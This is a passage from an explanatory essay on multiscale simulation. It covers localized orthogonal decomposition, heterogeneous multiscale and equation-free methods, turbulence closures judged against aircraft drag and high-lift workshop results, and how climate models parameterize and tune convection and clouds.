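where H is the width of a coarse cell, d is the number of dimensions and θ is less than 1. If m grows in proportion to log(1/H), the second term stays below the first and the error falls in proportion to H. The proof needs neither a period nor a gap between scales. According to *Localized orthogonal decomposition techniques for boundary value problems* (2013), the factor 1/H in the second term comes from the way the original method divides the correction among patches, and it leads to larger patches in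 practice.

*A Generalized Framework for Higher-Order Localized Orthogonal Decomposition Methods* (Hauck, Lozinski and Maier, 2025) proves that convergence is faster with more elaborate functions. If the heat source is smooth enough, halving H can cut the ideal method's gradient error by a factor of eight, even when the conductivity jumps. *Tangent-Space Multiscale Manifold Methods for Nonlinear Elliptic Problems* (2026) reports an error of about 1% in a numerical test on a nonlinear problem, with coarse cells eight times as wide as those of the reference solution.

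Most of the computing is in the preparation. Suppose a cube has 1,024 fine cells along each edge, about a billion in all, and 32 coarse cells along each edge. With three layers around each coarse cell, a patch contains 7³ = 343 coarse cells, or about 11 million fine ones. There are 32,768 patches, so the preparation handles up to 343 times as many fine cells as a single full calculation would. However, each patch fits on a modest computer, all the patches can run at once, and the final system has tens of thousands of unknowns instead of a billion. The total work falls only if the modeller reuses the functions for many heat sources or time steps.

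Belponer, Garay and colleagues (2025), in *Super-Localized Orthogonal Decomposition Method for Heterogeneous Linear Elasticity*, reduce the patch width from order H|log H| to H√|log H|. In the cube, this would make the final system about 6.5 times sparser. The faster decay that allows this reduction depends on an unproved conjecture in geometry, but they prove that the method is at least as effective as ordinary LOD.

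The bound has two weaknesses for a safety proof. First, the constant C depends on the contrast, and these theorems do not give its numerical value. *A localized orthogonal decomposition method for semi-linear elliptic problems* (2012) reports that a suitable patch size also depends on the contrast. Second, the bound limits only the root-mean-square error over the whole object. A root-mean-square error of 1% still allows an error of 100% throughout a ten-thousandth of the volume, which might be where a crack starts.

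Small choices in how the method is built can also spoil the error bound. Henning, Li and Sprekeler (2026), in *Stable localized orthogonal decomposition in Raviart–Thomas spaces*, describe an earlier version for flow through porous rock whose error estimate grew without limit as the fine mesh was refined. They trace this growth to an unstable way of separating coarse from fine functions, which they replace with a stable one.

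### Running the fine model only where a number is missing

The heterogeneous multiscale method (HMM) is for cases where the modeller knows the form of the coarse equation but not its coefficients. A macro solver advances the coarse state U on a grid too coarse to show the fine structure. Whenever the solver needs a missing number, such as the heat flow between two cells, the program builds a fine state in a small box at that place and runs the fine model, constrained so that averages over the box match U. It then returns the average of the resulting flow to the macro solver.

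For the steady heat equation, E and Engquist put a box one period wide at the centre of each coarse cell and allow the fine temperature to differ from the coarse one only by a periodic ripple. They obtain an error bound of C(H + ε/H), where H is the coarse cell width, ε is the period, and the second term comes from mismatches between neighbouring cells. Shrinking H reduces the first term but increases the second, so refining the coarse grid doesn't always improve the guarantee. If ε is 10⁻⁴, H + ε/H falls from 0.101 at H = 0.1 to 0.02 at H = 0.01, then rises back to 0.101 at H = 0.001.

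At H = 0.01 in three dimensions, the boxes fill a millionth of the volume. Halving ε shrinks each box but not the number of grid points inside it, which is why *Multiscale numerical methods for passive advection-diffusion in incompressible turbulent flow fields* (2015) describes the amount of computation as independent of the finest scale. For locally periodic materials, Liao and colleagues give an error of order δ + ε/δ when the boxes are δ wide instead of one period. The boxes therefore have to be wide compared with the structure but narrow compared with the object.

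Simulating only short bursts of time can similarly reduce computation if the fine state settles quickly. In one test, E and Engquist modelled heat flow in a material with conductivity 2 + sin(2πx/ε), starting each box with a straight temperature profile. The average flow is initially twice the gradient, because the arithmetic mean of the conductivity is 2. As heat redistributes within each period, the flow settles towards √3 (about 1.73) times the gradient, where √3 is the harmonic mean of the conductivity. This took about 35 fine steps, after which the macro solver could use the settled flow for a much longer step.

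Not every system settles in this way. When E and Engquist simulated a substance carried by a rapidly varying current, the flow kept oscillating and only its time average became steady. They also warn that the boxes can miss an effect entirely. For example, a box of fluid that starts with uniform density and velocity has no gradients for viscosity to act on, so the coarse model loses its viscosity. The usual analysis of HMM assumes scale separation, but *Heterogeneous Multiscale Method for elliptic problem without scale separation* (2024) shows that LOD is a special case of HMM, so the framework itself does not require scale separation.

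### Leaping ahead without an equation

Equation-free computing goes a step further and doesn't assume a form for the coarse equation. Kevrekidis, Gear and colleagues, in *Equation-Free Multiscale Computation*, require only that such an equation exists in principle, that the modeller knows which coarse variables it involves, and that a fine simulator is available. The user first lifts the coarse state, which means building a fine state with the same coarse values, for example by placing molecules at random with the right density. The simulator then runs for a short burst. Restriction reads off the coarse values again, and the last two readings give their rate of change. Finally, the user extrapolates over a long interval, lifts the result and starts again. If y_k and y_{k+1} are the last two readings, the leap over M fine steps is

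y_{k+1+M} = (M + 1) y_{k+1} − M y_k.

Kevrekidis and colleagues describe a simulator whose step is fixed at 10⁻⁶, although the solution is smooth enough for steps of 0.1. Running it continuously takes 100,000 steps per interval of 0.1. The leap replaces most of these steps, but it magnifies any fast disturbance that remains in the two readings. If each fine step multiplies the disturbance by r, a full cycle multiplies it by r^k [(M + 1)r − M], and this factor must stay between −1 and 1. The shortest stable burst for an interval of 0.1 is as follows.

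| Share of the disturbance lost per fine step | Fine steps needed | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17 | 5,900-fold |
| 10% | 89 | 1,100-fold |
| 1% | 688 | 145-fold |
| 0.1% | 4,547 | 22-fold |

The saving depends on scale separation, and processes of intermediate speed remove most of it. Random noise reduces it further. Independent errors of one part in a million in the two readings would grow to about 14% over a leap of this length, and getting the errors even that small by averaging would take about 10¹² particles. Measuring the rate over a longer stretch helps, and Kevrekidis and colleagues call reducing such noise crucial. Their own demonstrations were more cautious. In a test on a pair of reacting chemicals, they simulated only small boxes separated by gaps and alternated 200 fine steps with a leap of 200, and still reproduced the system's long-term oscillation.

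Lifting introduces a different error, because many fine states share the same coarse values and the user may pick an atypical one. Kevrekidis and colleagues rely on healing, the rapid return of the other variables to values that the coarse ones determine. But the coarse variables may also change during healing. Suppose substance A turns rapidly into B and back at equal rates, while A also decays slowly. The user takes the amount of A as the coarse variable and starts with A = 1 and no B. Almost at once, half of the A turns into B, and the user reads off 0.5 instead of 1. Faster conversion only makes this error appear sooner. *Implicit Methods for Equation-Free Analysis* (2013) notes more generally that an arbitrary lifting may fail to approximate the slow motion even when the scale separation is infinite.

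Its proposed fix is to compare only healed states. To find the coarse state that follows x after a time δ, the program lifts x and runs it for the healing time plus δ. It then searches for a y that gives the same reading when lifted and run for the healing time alone. In the example, the factor of one half affects both runs and cancels. The remaining error is exponentially small in the scale separation. *Convergence of equation-free methods in the case of finite time scale separation* (2017) studies the realistic case of a finite gap and compares this approach with constrained runs, which adjust the fine state after lifting. The error of constrained runs is of order (fast time/slow time)^m for a scheme of order m, so a second-order scheme with a hundredfold gap would have an error of about a constant times 10⁻⁴.

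Choosing too few coarse variables is harder to repair. For a model of rod-shaped molecules in a liquid crystal, Kevrekidis and colleagues found that the next variable relaxed about 500 times faster than the main measure of alignment, so one variable was enough. In some models of reactions on a surface, the densities of the molecules may not be enough because their arrangement also changes slowly. The user then has to add the probabilities of finding particular pairs side by side. *Multiscale analysis of re-entrant production lines*, which applies the method to factories, recommends checking whether the results depend on the details of the lifting. If two liftings of the same coarse state still evolve differently after healing, a slow variable is missing. Agreement is weaker evidence that no variable is missing, since both liftings may have given a missing variable the same value.

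The user also needs to know something about the unwritten equation, because the number of boundary conditions for each small box depends on the equation's highest spatial derivative. Li, in *Deciding the Nature of the "Coarse Equation" through Microscopic Simulations*, proposes running simulations from many random starting states that share the same value and first few derivatives at one point. If their rates of change at that point still differ, the equation must contain a higher derivative. *Some Critical Issues for the "Equation-Free" Approach to Multiscale Modeling* (2008) objects that the same system can appear to obey a first-order equation at one numerical setting of the test and a second-order equation at another. A more basic difficulty for a verifier is that the method supplies rates of change only at the states a simulation visits, so there is no formula from which to prove anything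 about other states.

A burst that is long enough at the start of a run can become too short if the gap between fast and slow processes changes. Karmakar and Dalal (2026), in *Generalised projective integration scheme in equation-free multiscale modelling*, note that existing schemes mostly assume a nearly constant gap. Their scheme lets the fine steps, bursts and leaps vary over time, and they report that it outperformed earlier leaping schemes and standard solvers on three test problems. Those problems have explicit equations, from which a user can calculate the speeds of the fast and slow processes. A user with only a microscopic simulator would have to estimate these speeds from the runs and notice when they change.

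## What happens in turbulence, where no gap separates the scales?

Fast flow past a large object is usually turbulent, meaning it breaks up into irregular eddies of many sizes. Large eddies pass their energy to smaller ones, and so on down to eddies so small that viscosity, the fluid's internal friction, turns their motion into heat. Around an airliner's wing, the largest eddies can be a metre across and the smallest a small fraction of a millimetre, with every size in between. Methods that rely on scale separation therefore lack the gap they need. Localized orthogonal decomposition needs no gap, but it suits materials whose fine structure is fixed, whereas eddies move and depend on the flow around them. Engineers instead use closures based on physical assumptions and measurements, usually without a proved error bound. Aircraft designers have compared these closures publicly since 2001, so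 their record is unusually well documented.

### Averaging creates new unknowns

For a fluid of constant density ρ, the Navier-Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to each small piece of fluid:

∂uᵢ/∂t + Σⱼ uⱼ ∂uᵢ/∂xⱼ = −(1/ρ) ∂p/∂xᵢ + ν ∇²uᵢ.

Here uᵢ is the velocity in direction i, p is the pressure and ν is the viscosity divided by the density. A further equation gives the condition that fluid neither appears nor disappears.

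An engineer who wants the average force on a wing doesn't need every eddy. Reynolds averaging splits the velocity into a mean and a fluctuation, uᵢ = Uᵢ + uᵢ′, and then averages the equations. The fluctuations average to zero, but their products don't. If the wind blows at 8 metres per second half the time and at 12 the other half, its mean is 10, but the mean of its square is 104 rather than 100. The second term of the equation contains a product of velocities, so averaging leaves a remainder of this kind:

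∂Uᵢ/∂t + Σⱼ Uⱼ ∂Uᵢ/∂xⱼ = −(1/ρ) ∂P/∂xᵢ + ν ∇²Uᵢ − Σⱼ ∂⟨uᵢ′uⱼ′⟩/∂xⱼ.

The angle brackets denote an average, and −ρ⟨uᵢ′uⱼ′⟩ is the Reynolds stress, the rate at which eddies carry momentum from one part of the flow to another. It has six independent components, which leaves four equations for ten unknowns (three mean velocities, the pressure and the six stresses).

One can derive an equation for the Reynolds stress. Subtracting the averaged equation from the original gives an equation for uᵢ′. Multiplying that by uⱼ′, adding the same expression with i and j exchanged, and averaging gives the rate of change of ⟨uᵢ′uⱼ′⟩. But the equation for uᵢ′ already contains products of two velocities, so the new equation contains averages of three, ⟨uᵢ′uⱼ′uₖ′⟩, which have ten independent components, as well as further unknowns that involve the pressure. The equation for the triple products contains quadruple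 products, which have 15 components, and so on without end. This is the closure problem, and it means the modeller has to cut the list somewhere and guess the rest, as with the couplings that decimation generates in a two-dimensional magnet.

### The cost of resolving every eddy

Direct numerical simulation avoids the closure problem by solving the original equations on a grid fine enough for the smallest eddies. The number of grid points depends on the Reynolds number, Re = UL/ν, where U is the speed of the flow, L is the size of the object and ν is the kinematic viscosity. Large eddies supply energy at a rate of about U³/L per unit mass, and viscosity removes it at the same rate, ε. The smallest eddies are roughly η = (ν³/ε)^(1/4) across, so L/η is about Re^(3/4). A three-dimensional grid therefore needs around (L/η)³ = Re^(9/4) points.

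For Re = 10⁷, which is typical of a large wing at low speed, that is about 6 × 10¹⁵ points. Three velocities and a pressure at each point would fill 180,000 terabytes for a single instant. The time step also has to shrink with η, so following the air as it travels a distance L takes roughly another Re^(3/4), or 180,000, steps. The total work grows as Re³, which means that a tenfold increase in Reynolds number requires a thousandfold increase in computing. By the same rule, the grid of 1,024³ points in the particle study by de Wit and colleagues corresponds to a Reynolds number of only about 10⁴. (These estimates omit constant factors and the extra demands of walls.)

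### Five fitted numbers in place of the eddies

Reynolds-averaged (RANS) models compute only the mean flow, and most of them assume that eddies act like an additional viscosity:

−⟨uᵢ′uⱼ′⟩ = ν_t (∂Uᵢ/∂xⱼ + ∂Uⱼ/∂xᵢ) − ⅔ k δᵢⱼ.

Here ν_t is the eddy viscosity and k is the kinetic energy of the fluctuations per unit mass. The assumption comes from an analogy with molecules, which produce ordinary viscosity by carrying momentum between layers of fluid. A molecule of air at sea level travels about 70 nanometres between collisions, a distance over which the mean velocity barely changes. An eddy can be as wide as the layer it mixes, so the analogy depends on a scale gap that turbulence doesn't have.

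The modeller still needs a value for ν_t. In the k-epsilon model, one of the most widely used, it is C_μk²/ε, and two more equations determine k and ε:

Dk/Dt = P − ε + ∇·[(ν + ν_t/σ_k) ∇k]

Dε/Dt = (ε/k)(C₁P − C₂ε) + ∇·[(ν + ν_t/σ_ε) ∇ε].

D/Dt is the rate of change seen by an observer moving with the mean flow, and P is the rate at which the mean flow transfers energy to the eddies. The equation for k follows the exact one fairly closely, whereas the equation for ε is largely an imitation of the k equation. The default constants in OpenFOAM, an open-source simulation program, are C_μ = 0.09, C₁ = 1.44, C₂ = 1.92, σ_k = 1.0 and σ_ε = 1.3. COMSOL's *The k-ε Turbulence Model* notes that the constants come from experiments.

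Two of the constants, C_μ and C₂, show how the fitting works. In part of the flow near a flat wall, P and ε balance, and the equations then require the shear stress divided by ρk to equal the square root of C_μ. Experimenters measure a ratio of about 0.3, so C_μ is about 0.09. When turbulence decays with no mean flow to sustain it, the model predicts that k falls as time to the power −1/(C₂ − 1), or −1.09. Measurements of turbulence behind a grid in a wind tunnel give exponents of roughly −1.1 to −1.3. The constants are therefore fitted to a few simple flows, and nothing in the derivation guarantees that they suit a complicated one.

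### Where the eddy-viscosity assumption breaks down

The formula makes the stress depend only on how the mean flow stretches and shears the fluid at that place and moment. In a simple shear flow it gives fluctuations of equal strength in all three directions, although real fluctuations along a wall are much stronger than those towards or away from it. Rumsey (2024), in *High-Lift Prediction Workshops*, explains that unequal fluctuations create a swirling motion deep in the corner between wing and body, which helps the air there stay attached to the surface. Ordinary eddy-viscosity models don't produce this motion, but many nonlinear versions of the formula can.

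Rotation causes a different failure. Spinning a whole channel of fluid strengthens the turbulence near one wall and weakens it near the other. The standard k-epsilon equations contain no term for this effect, because the spin changes neither the shear nor the energy supply P in the formula. Strong curvature similarly makes turbulence weaker over a convex surface than over a concave one. Corrections exist, but the Turbulence Modeling Resource, a website with documentation and test cases for RANS models, omits one curvature correction because programmers cannot implement it for general flows. Rumsey adds that RANS models often put too much eddy viscosity in the cores of vortices, which makes the simulated vortices fade too soon.

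Flow separation is the most serious problem for aircraft. Air close to a wing moves slowly, and where the pressure rises towards the rear it may stop and reverse, so that the flow leaves the surface. If this happens over enough of the wing, the aircraft stalls and loses lift. The eddies in a separated region are as large as the region itself and last long enough to travel through it, so the stress at one point depends on what happened upstream. An eddy viscosity computed from the local mean flow does not directly account for this. The k-epsilon model carries k and ε downstream, but it still makes the stress follow the local shear.

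Some models replace the eddy-viscosity assumption with equations for all six Reynolds stresses and approximate only the remaining unknowns. Rumsey reports that these and other improved models have typically done no better than simpler ones on landing configurations, probably because they don't handle separation any better. He considers it unclear whether RANS has reached a fundamental limit here, and doubts that machine-learned closures (covered in a later section) will bring a general improvement soon.

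### Computing the large eddies and modelling the small ones

Large-eddy simulation (LES) moves the cut to a smaller scale. It filters the velocity by averaging over a distance Δ, usually about one grid cell, and computes the filtered velocity ū as it changes in time. Filtering leaves an unknown stress much as averaging does:

τᵢⱼ = (the filtered value of uᵢuⱼ) − ūᵢūⱼ.

Most LES closures again use an eddy viscosity, as Sandia National Laboratories' *Turbulence Closure Models* sets out for one program. But the formula now has to represent only the small eddies, which differ less from one flow to another. The oldest version, the Smagorinsky formula, is

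ν_t = (C_s Δ)² |S̄|,

where |S̄| measures how fast the filtered flow is deforming. The best value of C_s is about 0.17 far from walls and 0.1 in a channel. Since the formula squares it, the two values give viscosities that differ by a factor of three.

The dynamic procedure estimates the coefficient during the simulation. It applies a second filter, typically twice as wide, to the computed velocities. The program resolves the eddies between the two widths, so it can calculate their stress exactly and choose the coefficient that makes the Smagorinsky formula, applied at both widths, come closest to that stress. The procedure assumes that one coefficient suits both widths, much as Kadanoff assumed that blocks of spins interact like single spins. This assumption is reasonable when both widths lie well inside the range of eddy sizes, but it fails near a wall, where the important eddies may be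 smaller than either width.

Energy sometimes flows from small eddies to large ones, which is called backscatter. In direct simulations this happens over a large share of the volume at any instant, although the net transfer is from large to small. The Smagorinsky viscosity is never negative, so it cannot represent backscatter. The dynamic procedure can produce negative values, but a negative viscosity amplifies disturbances and may make the simulation blow up. Users therefore average the coefficient over a region or replace negative values with zero, which removes some or all of the backscatter.

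Most of the computation goes into the flow near walls, because eddies get smaller towards the surface. By standard estimates, a tenfold increase in Reynolds number multiplies the number of grid points by about 70 if the simulation resolves the eddies next to the wall, but by only about ten if a formula for wall friction replaces those eddies, an approach called wall-modelled LES. Hybrid methods instead use RANS close to the wall and LES further out. Ashton, Batten and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid RANS/LES TFG*, attribute the growing use of such methods partly to faster and more accessible processors.

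### The record of the drag workshops

The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA) organises workshops at which teams simulate the same aircraft with their own codes. NASA's *Drag Prediction Workshop Grids* lists eight workshops on drag between 2001 and 2026. They mainly concern cruise, when the air mostly follows the wing and the lift coefficient, which measures lift relative to wing area and the pressure of the oncoming air, is moderate.

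AIAA's *AVIATION 2024 Touch Base* (2024) reports that codes in the seventh workshop (2022) gave consistent results up to a lift coefficient of about 0.61, where the aircraft starts to pitch up, but that results varied widely above it. The plotted curves had been aligned with the measurements near cruise, so the codes seem to agree more on changes from cruise than on absolute values. Similarly, only five solutions in the sixth workshop matched the test data once separation had changed the aircraft's pitching behaviour, according to AIAA's *CFD Drag Prediction Workshop VII (DPW-7)* (2024).

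The eighth took place in San Diego on 6 and 7 June 2026, jointly with a workshop on how air loads bend aircraft. One of its seven working groups studied the sources of scatter between codes, and AIAA planned to publish the results in a report.

### The record near stall

Workshops on high lift, which began in 2010, are a harder test. They cover landing and take-off, when slats extend from the front of the wing and flaps from the rear, and they focus on the maximum lift the wing reaches before it stalls.

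Part of the disagreement between codes came from programming. Rumsey reports that in 2017 only 6 of 19 codes reproduced the reference solution for Spalart-Allmaras, a standard RANS model, on a simple two-dimensional NASA test. By 2022 all but two of the submissions did so acceptably. Such tests show whether a code solves its equations correctly, but they do not address model-form error, which comes from wrong or missing equations.

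Results from the fifth High Lift Prediction Workshop, in August 2024, separate the two kinds of error quite clearly. The workshop's *Committee Summary* (2024), which describes its analysis as preliminary, covers a wing and body without slats or flaps at an angle of 11°. Carefully converged codes using the same RANS model gave lift coefficients between 1.076 and 1.080. Including other models and less careful runs widened the range to between 1.065 and 1.085. The wall-modelled LES results spread over about 0.1 and clustered around two values, 1.02 and 1.08. Nobody could tell which was right because no measurements existed for this case.

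The organisers had wind-tunnel data for three more complete aircraft. The table gives the scatter in lift coefficient. The organisers define scatter as 2√3 times the standard deviation, which is the full width of a uniform distribution with that standard deviation.

| Aircraft and angle | RANS | Hybrid | Wall-modelled LES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slats only, low angle | 0.048 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| Slats and flaps, low angle | 0.077 | 0.087 | 0.148 |
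| Slats, flaps and engines, low angle | 0.097 | 0.255 | 0.167 |
| Slats only, near maximum lift | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Slats and flaps, near maximum lift | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Slats, flaps and engines, near maximum lift | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Near maximum lift, results from RANS codes varied several times as much as results from methods that compute large eddies. Beyond stall, every RANS solution for the full landing configuration showed false separation behind the brackets that hold the slats, while every hybrid or wall-modelled solution had a more realistic pattern. At low angles, the newer methods had no such advantage. With flaps extended, RANS and hybrid codes tended to predict too little lift, and a group of wall-modelled codes too much. The samples were also small, with only 12 teams using wall-modelled LES (Kiris, 2024, *WMLES Technology Focus Group Summary*).

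Agreement between codes was a poor guide to accuracy. Near maximum lift, the hybrid codes agreed most closely for the aircraft with slats and flaps, with a scatter of 0.06, but their median was also furthest from the measurements in that case. The spread, if used as an error bar, would therefore have understated the error most there. A safety proof that took its bounds from a collection of models would have the same weakness, because models can share an error.

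Matching the measured lift isn't sufficient evidence either. Rumsey describes RANS results from 2017 and 2022 that got the lift near stall about right while predicting too much separation on the outer wing and too little near the body. *Wall-modeled large-eddy simulation based on building-block flows* (2022) found a similar cancellation in an earlier LES of a landing configuration at 7.05°. Its lift and drag were both correct because errors cancelled when the program added up the forces over the surface. A small change to the flaps could stop such errors from cancelling.

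These comparisons were also mostly open, since the organisers released wind-tunnel data for two of the three aircraft ten months before the 2024 workshop, and teams met regularly beforehand to compare results. Coleman, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Scale-Resolving Simulations for Aircraft High-Lift Applications*, acknowledge that the collective results were not truly blind. Their report summarises a NASA workshop of May 2025 on progress towards predicting maximum lift within 5%, a target meant to match the accuracy of certification flight tests. The participants agreed that wall-modelled LES had improved substantially, but nobody had yet demonstrated a true prediction for a representative aircraft shape that the field had not already used for validation.

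### What still needs a flight test

A 5% error in maximum lift changes the predicted stall speed by about 2.5%, because lift grows with the square of speed. US rules require a large airliner to approach the runway at no less than 1.23 times its reference stall speed. If a simulation overestimated maximum lift by 20%, the predicted stall speed would be about 9% too low, and the pilot's real margin above stall would be 12% instead of 23%.

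The same rules let a manufacturer show that an aircraft meets flight requirements by testing it, or by calculations that are based on test results and are as accurate as testing. The workshop results suggest where a closure could meet that standard. RANS is still the main tool for aircraft design, as Rumsey notes, and it is most dependable near cruise and for comparing similar designs. In 2017, for example, codes predicted the effect of adding an engine fairly well except near maximum lift. In 2024, individual teams also obtained plausible trends with Reynolds number, though their absolute values disagreed.

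Stall itself still needs physical tests. Coleman and colleagues conclude that methods that resolve large eddies cannot yet serve as a basis for certification by analysis, which would require accurate results for real aircraft over a wide range of flight conditions. The remaining gaps include where smooth flow turns turbulent, flow separation on the flaps, and wing roughness. Participants proposed icing, sideslip and the loss of an engine as further cases to tackle. Some thought certification by analysis was very far away, because manufacturers still encounter aerodynamic surprises in flight tests.

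## How do climate models represent clouds smaller than their grid?

The closures that matter most to climate modellers concern clouds. Modellers can't test these closures on the climate of 2100, whereas aircraft designers can check theirs in a wind tunnel. A conventional climate model divides the atmosphere into cells tens of kilometres wide or more, each with a single temperature, humidity and wind. A cumulus cloud, the heaped kind that forms where warm, moist air rises, is often only about a kilometre across. One cell may therefore contain dozens of clouds and a lot of clear air, and the model's equations cannot describe individual clouds. Climate modellers call a closure for processes smaller than the grid a parameterization.

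A model that left out these clouds would omit much of the heat that rises from the surface. Suppose that rising air fills 1% of a cell and moves at 5 metres per second, while the rest of the air sinks just fast enough to balance it. The average vertical velocity is zero, so the winds on the model's grid carry no heat upward. But if each kilogram of rising air holds 3,000 joules more than its surroundings, including the heat its vapour will release, the clouds carry about 150 watts per square metre, compared with the average of about 240 watts per square metre that the Earth absorbs from sunlight. As with the Reynolds stress, the missing term is the average of a product, in this case vertical velocity times energy.

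### What a convection scheme computes

Most convection schemes treat the clouds in a grid cell as one or more rising plumes. At each time step, the scheme calculates how the temperature of some air near the surface would change if it rose. The air would cool as it expanded, but condensing water vapour would release heat. If the air would end up warm enough relative to its surroundings to keep rising by itself, the scheme starts convection.

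The strength of the convection is the mass flux M, the mass of air that rises through each square metre of the cell per second. In the example above it is 0.05 kilograms. On the way up, the plume draws in outside air at a rate ε per metre (entrainment) and loses cloudy air at a rate δ (detrainment), so that

dM/dz = (ε − δ) M.

Entrainment dilutes the plume. In uniform surroundings, the plume's extra energy falls to 37% of its initial value after 5 kilometres if the entrainment rate ε is 0.2 per kilometre, and to 14% if ε is 0.4. Cloud height therefore depends strongly on ε, which varies from cloud to cloud. The model uses another formula to calculate how much of the condensed water becomes rain, some of which evaporates on the way down.

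The scheme then returns heating and moistening to the grid. If s is the heat plus gravitational energy of a kilogram of air in the cell, and s_c is the same quantity inside the cloud, a simple version of the heating is

ρ ∂s/∂t = M ∂s/∂z + δM (s_c − s) − Le,

where ρ is the density of air, L is the heat needed to evaporate a kilogram of water and e is the rate of evaporation. The first term on the right usually dominates. It represents air that sinks between the clouds to replace what has risen, and warms as it is compressed. A similar equation for moisture shows that the sinking air also dries the cell. Every term except evaporation is proportional to M, but the plume equations don't fix how much air enters the clouds at their base, so the scheme needs one more assumption.

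### Quasi-equilibrium and the grey zone

The most influential assumption comes from Arakawa and Schubert (1973), in *Interaction of a Cumulus Cloud Ensemble with the Large-Scale Environment*. In the journal version of 1974, Arakawa and Schubert define a cloud work function A, which measures the total buoyancy available to a given type of cloud. Large-scale winds, radiation and heating from the surface raise A at a rate F. The clouds use it up at a rate KM, because they warm the air around them and so reduce their own buoyancy:

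dA/dt = F − KM.

The quasi-equilibrium assumption is that clouds respond much faster than F changes, so A stays nearly constant and M = F/K. With several types of cloud, M becomes a list and K a matrix, since each type affects the others.

Quasi-equilibrium requires scale separation in both time and space. In time, it makes the same approximation as the memoryless model in the Mori-Zwanzig example. It therefore suits weather systems that develop over days better than the daily cycle over land, where heating changes within hours. *Recent progress and review of issues related to Physics Dynamics Coupling* (2016) describes a convection scheme that systematically started tropical convection too early in the day, until a new version delayed it towards the evening.

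A grid cell has to be large enough to contain many clouds but small compared with a weather system. Suppose deep clouds occur at random, with an average of one per 100 square kilometres. A cell 100 kilometres wide then contains about 100 of them, give or take 10. A cell 10 kilometres wide contains one on average, but more than a third of these cells contain none, so M can no longer be predicted from F.

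Mapes (1997) objects that the separation is artificial even on coarse grids, because heat released by deep clouds also drives large-scale motions. The rising air that modellers treat as the cause of convection is then partly its result. Mapes also argues that the observations Arakawa and Schubert offered in support would hold however convection varied, and so can't confirm that large scales control the clouds. Modellers still use quasi-equilibrium widely.

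The grey zone is the range of grid sizes at which a model partly resolves a process. According to *Cumulus parameterization controls simulated rainfall more than microphysics* (2026), a 9-kilometre grid is already in the grey zone for convection, and models resolve deep convection adequately only when the spacing is well below 1 kilometre. Between these spacings, a large storm covers a few cells. The model's winds start to produce an updraught, usually too wide and too slow, while the convection scheme acts on the same air. The two may add the same heating twice, or the scheme may use up the buoyancy before the resolved storm can grow. *Recent progress and review of issues related to Physics Dynamics Coupling* considers the balance between resolved and parameterised convection especially hard to find at around 5 kilometres.

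The 2026 paper tested six combinations of schemes for rainfall over the western Himalaya. The choice of convection scheme affected rainfall more than the choice of microphysics scheme (the formulas for droplets and ice), except for heavy rain. Comparing average rainfall would therefore be a poor guide to which component matters most for floods.

### Tuning, and the errors it can hide

Cloud schemes contain many numbers that theory does not determine, such as the entrainment rate and the size of ice particles. Modellers tune these numbers, adjusting them until the simulation matches observations. *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* (Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of climate modelling groups. According to RealClimate's summary, almost all of them tuned the balance between incoming and outgoing radiation at the top of the atmosphere, usually by adjusting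 uncertain cloud parameters. *Reduction of systematic errors in climate models* (Hourdin, Rio and colleagues, 2017) explains why better schemes still need tuning. A realistic surface temperature requires radiation to be accurate to about 1 watt per square metre, and the uncertainty in simulated radiation is much larger.

The European project nextGEMS built two global models with unusually fine grids. One of them, IFS-FESOM, had too little low cloud. Segura, Pedruzo-Bagazgoitia and colleagues (2025), in *nextGEMS*, report that the team slowed the erosion of cloud edges by a third, lowered a limit on the size of ice particles from 60 to 40, and made several similar changes. Together these increased reflected sunlight by about 5 watts per square metre and reduced the heat escaping to space by about 3. Each of these two effects is about as large as that of doubling carbon dioxide, which is roughly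 4 watts per square metre.

Tuning can make a climate model reflect the right total amount of sunlight even when its cloud cover and cloud reflectivity are both wrong. Suppose real clouds cover 60% of the sky and reflect half the sunlight that hits them, while a model's clouds cover 75% and reflect 40%. In both cases, clouds reflect 30% of the sunlight overall. If warming then removes clouds from 1% of the sky, the real Earth absorbs an extra 1.7 watts per square metre, but the model absorbs only 1.4. A team led by Coulon-Decorzens found an error of this kind in a single-column version of a climate model. Because the radiation code ignored the effects of clouds' three-dimensional shape, it made them reflect too little when the sun was low, and tuning could match the correct radiation only by adding too much cloud.

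Coarse grids can also hide programming errors. Segura and colleagues found bugs in both nextGEMS models that had caused no obvious problems at lower resolution. On the fine grid, one model lost enough energy to shift the global surface temperature by about 2 °C, and a water leak in the other increased rainfall by 4.6%. More generally, Saravanan (2021) points out that tuning reduces errors for present and past climates but cannot guarantee that a model will predict future climate correctly.

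### How clouds spread the forecasts of warming

Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. It equals −F/λ. Here F is the extra energy trapped by the doubling, and λ, the feedback parameter, is the change in the planet's energy balance per degree of warming. In a stable climate λ is negative because a warmer planet loses more heat. Cloud feedback is the part of λ due to changes in clouds, and a positive value adds to the warming.

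If F is 4 watts per square metre and the other feedbacks add up to −1.75, a cloud feedback of 0.10 gives a sensitivity of 2.4 °C, 0.45 gives 3.1 °C and 0.80 gives 4.2 °C. Each equal increase in the cloud feedback therefore adds more warming than the last.

Climate sensitivity ranges from 1.8 to 5.6 °C in CMIP6, the latest completed generation of an international comparison of climate models. *Cloud Feedback Uncertainty in the Equatorial Pacific Across CMIP6 Models* (Hill, Finney and Zelinka, 2025) identifies cloud feedback as the largest uncertainty in estimating sensitivity. *Recent Cloud Controlling Factor Analyses Indicate Higher Climate Sensitivity* (Wilson Kemsley, Nowack and Ceppi, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.70 between the two across 46 models from the last two generations, which corresponds to about half the variance.

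The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses more than the range of the models to estimate climate sensitivity. An early range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C rested on just two models, according to *Statistical Noise and Missing Forcing Limit Estimates of Earth's Feedback* (2026). A 2020 assessment by Sherwood and colleagues instead combined the warming since the 19th century, evidence from past climates, and physical understanding of each feedback. It used Bayes' rule, which favours the sensitivities that fit all the evidence together. The IPCC's 2021 report also drew on several lines of evidence and gave a best estimate of 3 °C.

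| Estimate | Central value (°C) | 90% range (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Sherwood and colleagues, 2020 | 3.1 | 2.3 to 4.7 |
| IPCC, 2021 | 3 | 2 to 5 |
| Wilson Kemsley and colleagues, 2026 | 3.35 | 2.5 to 5.0 |
| Cooper and colleagues, 2026 | 2.8 | 2.1 to 4.0 |

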